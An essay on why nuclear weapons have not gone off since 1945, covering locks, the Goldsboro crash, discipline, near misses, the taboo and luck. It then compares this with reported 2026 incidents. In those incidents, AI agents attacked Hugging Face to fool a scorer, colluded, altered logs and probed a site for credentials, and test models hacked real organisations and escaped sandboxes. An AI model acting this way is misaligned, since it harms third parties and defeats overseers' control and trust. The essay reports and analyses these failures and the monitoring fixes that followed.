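Nuclear weapons have a better record than nuclear reactors. Nobody has used one in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, and none has caused a nuclear explosion by accident, although several bombers carrying them have crashed. This record is harder to explain than a meltdown because investigators have no disaster to reconstruct.

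A weapon could go off because of a crash or a fire, because somebody armed it without permission, because a false alarm led a government to retaliate, or because a leader decided to use it. Hardware protects mainly against accidents and unauthorised use. Disciplined staff help prevent both, and also help prevent retaliation after a false alarm. Only leaders' restraint, whether moral or from fear of retaliation, prevents deliberate use. Luck may have helped prevent all four.

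### Locks on the weapons

According to Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, the basic difficulty is that a government wants a weapon that always works when ordered to and never goes off otherwise, but a device that helps with one aim can easily harm the other.

Around 1960, American inspectors visited allied air bases in Europe where fighter-bombers with German or Turkish pilots stood ready to take off carrying American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if a pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the inspection team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

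In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy committed the government to buying permissive action links for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. The earliest were three-digit mechanical combination locks. Later electronic versions take codes of 6 or 12 digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers also put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass it should ruin the weapon. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, arming a weapon requires two different codes, so one person can't do it alone.

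These locks protect weapons only if people use them properly. American commanders resisted them for years because they feared that a locked weapon might not work when they needed it. They eventually accepted the locks, partly because locked weapons were safer to spread out in a crisis. In 1981, almost 20 years after Kennedy's order, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that in the 1970s the launch code for Minuteman missiles in the United States was eight zeros. The Air Force denies ever using that code.

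The locks on nuclear weapons make theft and unauthorised use much harder, but they don't stop a president who has the codes. So they can't explain why no leader has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945.

### The Goldsboro accident

Early atomic bombs were fairly safe in a crash because crews kept the fissile core separate from the explosives until they needed the weapon. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the core already inside. These were ready for immediate use, but their safety depended on switches and circuits. In 1959, researchers at Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, called safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

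On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each was about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly deto­nated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One of them went through nearly all the steps of a real attack:

1. The bomb bay twisted as the aircraft came apart, which pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have removed from the cockpit.
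2. As the bomb fell out, it pulled a cable free, and a generator began to supply it with power.
3. Switches that respond to air pressure operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the main batteries came on.
4. The bomb hit the ground, which crushed a switch in it and sent the signal to fire.
5. The signal had no effect because one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

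The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its arming sequence stopped earlier. But the impact turned its safety switch to "armed" and broke the contacts that the switch needed to work.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that one "low voltage switch stood between the United States and a major catastrophe", as Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reports. Wellerstein quotes a Sandia film in which engineers explain that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed in the accident, while others could say that every switch but one had operated. According to the film, people or faults had accidentally operated the same type of switch in some 30 other incidents.

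The pessimists have the better case here. Engineers include several safety devices so that one can fail without causing a disaster, but at Goldsboro three of the four failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The crash caused all three failures, much as one wave disabled most of Fukushima's generators. Even so, the fourth device, which engineers had included deliberately, prevented a detonation.

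### How a bomb can stay inert in a crash

Sandia's engineers later developed a design that relies less on a single switch. They enclosed the parts that fire the weapon in an electrical barrier, which power can cross only through two devices called strong links. One responds only to a signal showing that a person means to arm the weapon. Stray current in a burning aircraft is very unlikely to produce that signal. The other responds only to the conditions of a real flight to the target, such as a missile's acceleration.

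The barrier encloses weak links, which are parts that the weapon needs in order to fire but that fail early in an accident, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail and disable the weapon while the strong links are still intact. Engineers estimate that a strong link would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents. If the two strong links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than 1 in a million.

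A separate rule covers the conventional explosives, which have to go off evenly all around the core to start a full nuclear explosion. A weapon is "one-point safe" if a detonation that starts at a single point in these explosives has less than a 1 in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion with more energy than four pounds of TNT.

In plane crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the conventional explosives in hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. These crashes are the best evidence that hardware has prevented accidental nuclear explosions, since neither discipline nor moral restraint could have stopped one once the conventional explosives had detonated.

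The safer designs still needed funding, and many officials were reluctant to provide it. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a history of the subject by William Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia for some 30 years. In 1974 a Sandia vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. Stevens says the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly responded by delaying. When Sandia's staff showed officials weapon parts damaged by fire and crushing, some took this as an attack on their management and reacted angrily. One of the weapons that worried Sandia, a short-range missile, stayed on bombers ready for take-off until 1990, after Congress and the *Washington Post* had taken an interest.

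### Relying on discipline

Britain has relied much more on its armed forces' professionalism. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who used to be responsible for nuclear command policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains in *United Kingdom* (2019) that Britain's missile submarines have no permissive action links because of a policy called "last resort". Each prime minister writes a secret letter to every submarine's captain, who may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that an attack has devastated Britain. If a submarine needed a code from London to launch its missiles, destroying London would disarm it, so each one sails with everything it needs to launch.

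The main safeguard on Britain's nuclear-armed submarines is that nobody can launch alone. Two authorised people handle the prime minister's order at every stage. The Ministry of Defence said that coded locks "are not relevant" to the submarines because key members of the 150-person crew must work together to launch, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

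British aircraft carried bombs without coded locks until the 1990s. The BBC reported in 2007 that crews armed the WE177 bomb with a key like one for a bicycle lock. In the 1960s Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser for defence, had recommended coded locks, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders. Anonymous contributors to the aviation forum thread *WE177* also remember a single set of keys, a rule that nobody could be alone near the weapon, and strict procedures for handing it over.

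No unauthorised use of a British weapon is known, which shows that a country can do without coded locks for a long time. But Britain had only a few hundred weapons at most and, unlike the United States, did not station them with foreign pilots. Its procedures also didn't depend on everyone being trustworthy, since a submarine captain who went mad would still have needed many other people to cooperate to launch a missile.

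The United States has had both locks and strict procedures, and its procedures have sometimes failed badly. On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads that nobody on board knew about. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, the plan was to move two groups of six cruise missiles after staff had removed their warheads. Someone replaced one group with another in the plan, but the crews' daily work documents still listed the original group, whose warheads had not been removed.

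The people who opened the weapons store, those who towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew all had instructions to verify what the missiles carried, but none did so properly. A crew in Louisiana later followed the correct procedure and found the warheads.

The four checks were not independent, because the crews probably all believed that the missiles were empty. Shortcuts had also become routine. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and come before any other work, but crews had started hitching up the trailer before the check was finished. Missiles without warheads had once been marked with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 Minot used only a single sheet of paper.

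The Defense Science Board blamed the incident on a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. Experts had warned the Pentagon about this decline for at least ten years, with little effect. Vigilance had faded in the way Weinberg feared it would in nuclear power. The warheads' safety devices, however, did not depend on anyone knowing that the warheads were on the plane.

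### Sagan's test of the two accident theories

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the best-known study of whether good organisation explains the absence of accidents. Sagan used American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's normal accident theory with the Berkeley group's high reliability theory. He thought the case was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. His sources included interviews with officers, internal military histories and other declassified records, many of which he requested under the Freedom of Information Act.

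The lack of a catastrophe was consistent with both theories, so Sagan looked for evidence of what had happened behind the scenes. If the Berkeley group was right, he expected serious near misses to be rare, backups to have made the system safer, and the organisation to have learned from its mistakes. If Perrow was right, he expected to find many near misses, some caused by the backups, and officials who had hidden mistakes to protect themselves.

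He found several dangerous incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 alone:

- **A sabotage alarm.** A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin turned this into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots thought that war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. The intruder in Duluth was probably a bear.
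- **A test launch.** The Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test of a long-range missile from California, although it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Soviet observers could have mistaken the test for an attack.
- **A test tape.** Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Somebody had been running a tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

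Sagan used the 1968 crash of a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs near Thule as an example of a backup that created a new danger. The United States had a radar station at Thule to detect Soviet missiles. It kept a B-52 flying nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it. If the plane had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the plane, as they would have expected in a Soviet attack.

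Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory more strongly. He also found that the military had often learned little from these incidents, because admitting a mistake could damage careers and budgets. American bombers kept flying on alert with nuclear weapons on board for seven years after Goldsboro, until the Thule crash.

Sagan's evidence shows that the system was much less safe than it looked from outside. It is less helpful for choosing between the theories, because something stopped each incident before it became a disaster. Nobody has a full list of the mistakes that the military caught early and easily, so we can't tell how typical his cases were.

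### The false alarm of September 1983

The most famous false alarm happened in the Soviet Union just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and soon four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad.

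Petrov told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm. He thought the United States would start a war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was unreliable, and ground radars had detected nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov may have saved the world, as popular accounts often say, but the evidence doesn't establish it. He had no power to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the radars to confirm it. Still, they would have had only minutes to decide, and a confident warning from the officer on duty would have made a mistaken launch more likely.

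Petrov's good judgment is hard to classify as discipline. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack, whereas he had trained as an engineer. People at Minot needed to follow the procedure more closely, but Petrov needed to doubt the equipment's warning. An organisation that wants both behaviours has to teach people when to depart from the rules, which is roughly what the Berkeley group saw on aircraft carriers.

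AI could make this kind of doubt harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, points out that a human decision may mean little if people rely on AI's assessment of a threat or have no time to check it. Petrov could compare satellite data with radar data, but an officer might not be able to do so if an AI system had already combined them into one confident assessment.

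### Moral restraint or fear of retaliation?

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) makes the main case for moral restraint as the reason nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945. It draws on American government records to study decisions about nuclear weapons from Hiroshima to the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945, American leaders hardly questioned whether to use the bomb. By 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they somehow had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which they evidently saw as a real constraint. During the Vietnam War, and again in 1991, senior officials gave the nuclear option little serious consideration.

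Deterrence is the standard alternative explanation. A leader who expects nuclear retaliation has a selfish reason not to attack first, even without any moral objection. This explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war. It explains less well why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against countries that couldn't retaliate with them, such as the Soviet Union before 1949, North Vietnam and Iraq.

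Supporters of deterrence can answer that China and the Soviet Union might have defended North Vietnam. There were also practical reasons for restraint. Physicists advising the Pentagon, including Freeman Dyson, studied using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and reported in 1967 that the weapons would offer no decisive advantage. The enemy's troops were mostly too scattered to make good targets, and American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side got nuclear weapons. T.V. Paul argued in a 2009 book that leaders mainly worried about their countries' reputations and about setting a precedent. He called non-use a tradition, which is a weaker restraint than a taboo because leaders could give it up if their interests changed.

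The behaviour of countries without nuclear weapons gives Tannenwald's argument some support. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973 although their leaders probably believed that Israel had the bomb, and Argentina invaded the British-ruled Falkland Islands in 1982. All three governments seem to have assumed that nuclear retaliation was very unlikely. But they may have assumed this because their aims were limited, since neither war clearly threatened the survival of Israel or Britain at the start.

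The effects of taboo and deterrence are also hard to separate because both usually lead to the same decision. The best test would be a war in which a nuclear-armed country was losing, its enemy had no bomb or nuclear-armed protector, and a nuclear strike would have helped. Vietnam comes closest, but North Vietnam had nuclear-armed protectors and a nuclear strike would not have helped. It is therefore reasonable to credit deterrence with most of the restraint between nuclear powers. Moral objections probably helped protect countries without the bomb, though nobody knows how leaders would have behaved if nuclear weapons had been more useful.

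### What the public says about using the bomb

Researchers have tried to get round this problem by inventing such cases and asking the public about them. For a 2013 article, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and both would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers randomly varied the chance of success, then asked which attack people preferred.

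Sagan and Valentino made the choice harder in a 2017 article based on a 2015 survey. In their scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and the United States had invaded. If the invasion continued, 20,000 American soldiers would die. The alternative was to shock Iran into surrender by bombing Mashhad, its second-largest city. Different groups of respondents read different versions of the attack.

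| Survey | Attack | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Nuclear, as likely to succeed as a conventional attack (90% each) | 19% |
| Syria | Nuclear, twice as likely to succeed (90% against 45%) | 51% |
| Iran | Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Iran | Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Iran | Conventional bombing, killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |

Americans were somewhat averse to nuclear weapons. Most rejected them when conventional missiles would work equally well, and the conventional bombing of Mashhad was about 11 percentage points more popular than the nuclear attack that would kill as many people. But a taboo should hold even when nuclear weapons offer a military advantage, and for many people this aversion didn't. In the Syrian experiment, people who opposed nuclear use seemed to worry mainly that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear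 weapons against America or its allies.

Most later studies had similar results. In 2019 Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino reported a survey of 3,000 Americans about attacking North Korea first. About a third preferred a nuclear strike, and that share barely changed when the expected number of North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that many people in Britain, France and Israel also supported a nuclear strike if it was more likely to work. However, in a 2020 article, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the Iran experiment and found that support for bombing civilians fell when people first considered the law and ethics of war, both of which a president's advisers would normally raise.

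One way a taboo could restrain leaders is through fear of voters, and the surveys are good evidence about this. They suggest that an American president who used nuclear weapons to save American soldiers might well have public support, at least initially. Similarly, in a Gallup poll of November 1951, during the Korean War, about half of Americans favoured using atomic bombs on military targets, but President Truman did not use them.

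These surveys are poor evidence about leaders' own beliefs, which were Tannenwald's main subject. Respondents spend a few minutes on an invented crisis and don't face the consequences of their choice. They are also told exactly how many soldiers the bomb will save, which no president could know. Reid Pauly came closer to studying real decision-makers in a 2018 article. He examined records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. War games are also artificial, but the players knew the subject and had to deal with an enemy who responded.

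### How much was luck?

The world has been lucky if disaster was fairly likely but didn't happen. If the chance of a nuclear weapon going off, in war or by accident, has been the same every year, *p*, then the chance of 81 years without such a detonation, from August 1945 to August 2026, is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Chance in each year | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
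| 5% | 2% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5 per cent hard to believe, but it is compatible with 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the world would have needed only a little luck to avoid an explosion so far, and the chance of at least one in the next 81 years would be 56 per cent. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 and 1 per cent equally likely should now put a probability of about 68 per cent on the lower figure. The record is therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two, although the difference matters a great deal.

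The real risk has also varied. It was probably much higher in October 1962 than in most years, so an average is a poor guide to the risk in the next crisis. The record is also harder to interpret for a war that would kill everyone, because people can examine it only if no such war has happened, however likely one was. This problem doesn't apply to a single accidental explosion or a small nuclear war, which would have left plenty of survivors.

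Reliable hardware, disciplined officers, frightened leaders or a moderate amount of luck could each explain 81 years without a wartime or accidental detonation, so that record alone can't show which explanation is right. Near misses are more informative, especially if researchers ask whether whatever prevented disaster was planned. The switch at Goldsboro was a planned safeguard, though a worryingly unreliable one. The officer who drove onto the runway at Volk Field was improvising, so his success is better evidence of luck. But most of the known cases are American. Other nuclear-armed states have released much less, so a short list of near misses may only reflect secrecy.

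Officials have sometimes treated the lack of accidental detonations as proof of safety. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reported that they could not calculate how unsafe some American weapons would be in a severe accident. According to the National Security Archive's account of Goldsboro, senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, there would have been a 74 per cent chance of no accidental detonation in the roughly 30 years to that point.

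## Does the argument hold when the technology acts by itself?

The claim that people and organisations decide the outcome comes from nuclear weapons, which have no aims of their own. When six nuclear warheads were mistakenly flown across the United States in 2007, everyone responsible had lost track of them, but the warheads did nothing. An AI agent can carry on working when nobody is watching it, and it sometimes does things nobody asked for, so the claim may not hold for AI.

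The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made this objection several times. He points out that a nuclear bomb can't choose whom to kill or invent a more powerful bomb, so people still make the decisions about it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay about his book *Nexus*, he writes that AI "isn't a tool—it is an agent". At Davos in January 2026 he called AI a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to The News' *When AI decides* (2026). Modi's comparison of AI with satellite navigation assumes that the driver chooses the direction, but nobody can rely on that if Harari is right.

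"Agent" is a loose word, though. A thermostat acts without human approval, and Chernobyl's automatic controls moved rods by themselves. Such machines can do harm if they break or are badly designed, but they don't look for another way when something stops them. An AI agent can, which makes the objection serious even if the AI isn't conscious or hostile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, take the objection much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly like this:

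1. Developers don't write an AI's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training.
2. Many different aims would produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers can't tell which aims they have created.
3. The difference appears when the AI gets options it didn't have before. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them.
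4. An AI far more capable than people would pursue its odd aims very effectively, and would use up things that people need to live.

On this view, it hardly matters whether a hospital or a terrorist uses such an AI, because it wouldn't serve either of them. Developers could reply that they will correct bad aims as they find them, just as reactor operators learned from Three Mile Island. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the equivalent accident with superintelligence to learn from it. They still believe people decide the outcome, but earlier, when they choose whether to build superintelligence. They want governments to ban its development everywhere and monitor large stocks of AI chips.

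### What people still decide

The usual reply to Harari is that people choose what to train, how to test it, when to release it and when to switch it off. Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025) calls his view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Electe's business newsletter *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* argues that the word "agent" lets the people who make the decisions escape responsibility. If the danger is commercial incentives operating through a tool, the remedy is to change the incentives. Gerald Curtis similarly objected to blaming the Fukushima disaster on Japanese culture.

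The complaint about responsibility is fair, but it doesn't prove that AI is a tool. A company's incentives can lead it to train a system that does things the company doesn't want. In that case, both the people and the system would need attention.

Harari doubts that switching AI off will remain practical. In Noema's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*, he accepts that people could stop an unauthorised missile launch, but asks how anyone would pull the plug on the Industrial Revolution. His argument rests on people's dependence on AI, so it would be nearly as strong if every AI were perfectly obedient. It doesn't yet apply to a model that is still being trained, because few people outside the company would miss it.

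People may not always choose what to train either. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers were still in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If AI systems design the next training run, "people decide" will be true only to the extent that someone understands the design and can reject it.

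### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means that a person intentionally uses AI to do harm, while misalignment can do harm even if nobody intends any. Companies plan for the two separately. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, has one goal of preventing dangerous use and another of ensuring that models don't cause harm autonomously.

Users' values directly affect misuse, since a society with fewer would-be attackers will have fewer attacks. They have little effect on misalignment, because a misaligned AI can behave just as badly for a kind and honest user as for anyone else. Checking customers' identities and punishing offenders won't help with misalignment either.

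Some cases are mixed. In October 2026 a research company, Trajectory Labs, asked AI agents to find the official answers to maths problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an article on a Russian technology site, about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the set of problems they were asking about. They looked for administrators' credentials, and some posed as Epoch's staff. Nobody had told them to do either. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

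The researchers at Trajectory Labs meant no harm, but their instructions made harm more likely. Users can therefore prevent some misaligned behaviour by being careful about what they ask for, and that care depends more on their competence than on their morals.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The main one was an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

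The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

No user had asked for any of this. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents expected, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

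Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report, gave an early and fairly reassuring interpretation, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later investigation was less reassuring because it found that agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

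Investigators asked what failed at Chernobyl, and that question is useful here too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes failures in the system's behaviour, the technical barriers and the company's habits.

The agents cheated, communicated without permission, took on goals from one another and rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

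The barriers failed partly because the isolated environment had unknown flaws. But OpenAI had also left out protections it gives its customers. When it repeated the test with its ordinary ChatGPT set-up, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

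OpenAI's staff had several warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know how significant the messages were, and the tests soon resumed. This resembles what happened after the Davis-Besse incident of 1977, when an engineer understood the danger but his warning didn't reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

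The agents' behaviour also came partly from OpenAI's decisions. The company found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, just as no Soviet engineer intended a control rod to speed up the reaction. But people designed the training and could have checked it better.

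Most of what is known about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company, and their agreement didn't cover its safeguards or response. The evidence about the agents is much stronger, because the investigators saw more than a thousand unedited records of what the agents did.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The three models reacted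 differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package in a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it. Its written reasoning noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was simulated.
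- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic first concluded, in July, that these were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it revised that conclusion and disclosed a fourth case, from January. It now blamed the models for recklessness and for "biased reasoning", meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The second explanation of Chernobyl shifted blame from the operators to the reactor's design and the wider organisation, whereas Anthropic's shifted it towards the models' behaviour. Both initial explanations had relied too much on a source with an interest in the outcome. In Anthropic's case, it had largely accepted what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

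Experiments support the new diagnosis. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and gave it clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop also looked less impressive, because the model carried on in most reruns.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were still willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time. This result is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

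Even rare misbehaviour matters when a company runs a system many times. Anthropic's July search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would produce about four more bad runs, and the chance of none would be under 2 per cent. The true rate is uncertain because many runs may have had no working connection and the search missed some records.

Anthropic's practices were also at fault. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that an April break-in went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The January case went unnoticed for even longer, until Anthropic found it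 in August.

### Did the companies' habits cause the behaviour?

A poorly run company might fail to contain a dangerous system, or it might make the system dangerous itself. Anthropic tested the second possibility by deliberately training a model on 80 flawed tasks. Models had already cheated on some of these tasks in real training, and a quality review had found that they could cheat on the rest. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own rewards. Before this training, the model didn't behave nearly as badly.

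That is closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the history of reactor accidents. It shows that careless training can cause this kind of behaviour, though the tests were only simulations and Anthropic had filled the training with bad tasks. Real training also included some bad tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about a task as false alarms.

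But good habits may not be enough. Anthropic had put a lot of effort into checking its training tasks, but it couldn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its tests before release hadn't revealed how serious the problem was. Nobody can yet inspect a model's aims the way engineers inspect a pump, knowing what a sound one looks like. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim in the second step of their argument.

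| | System's behaviour | Technical barriers | Organisation's habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents cheated, persisted and recruited one another | Isolation had unknown flaws, and customers' safeguards were off | Staff had warnings from late May but let the work continue |
| Anthropic | Models explained away signs of danger, or ignored them | The internet connection was open, and customers' safeguards were off | Nobody had checked the connection or read the records in time |

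Preventing any one of these failures might have avoided most of the harm. The safeguards show how the causes overlap. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three original incidents. Both companies had such technical controls but had chosen to test models without them to measure the models' full abilities.

Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests before release, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear comparison adds Google to the list of companies whose models reached the internet without permission. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said in its reply to a lawsuit by California that such risks arise at every large developer. OpenAI has an interest in saying this, but bad management at one company is still a poor explanation on its own for incidents at several. The technology may be hard to control,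 or the companies may all be in too much of a hurry, and both could easily be true.

The view that users' values decide the outcome explains these cases poorly. The users here were the companies' own testers, who were trying to find out how dangerous the models were, and kinder testers would have got the same result. The view that institutions decide the outcome explains the cases much better, since both companies could have tested more safely and acted on problems sooner.

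The incidents only partly support Yudkowsky and Soares. Training did produce behaviour the developers didn't want, and at OpenAI some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group. But Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their actions, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The attack also took days, so people had time to stop it. A much more capable system might leave them less time, and the events of 2026 can't settle how it would behave.

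### What the companies changed

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks and was the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause, according to Nolan (2026). Anthropic also stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities until the testers accepted new rules, which now require them to confirm that each task is solvable and to tell the model what is off limits.

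OpenAI began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. It also requires monitoring of its more powerful models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when work continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

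On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were made, an agent from another internal research model left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened. No court has yet tested the claim. If it is right, OpenAI had become much better at noticing trouble but was still slow to act on it. In the summer, it had taken nearly eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access to understand what was happening.

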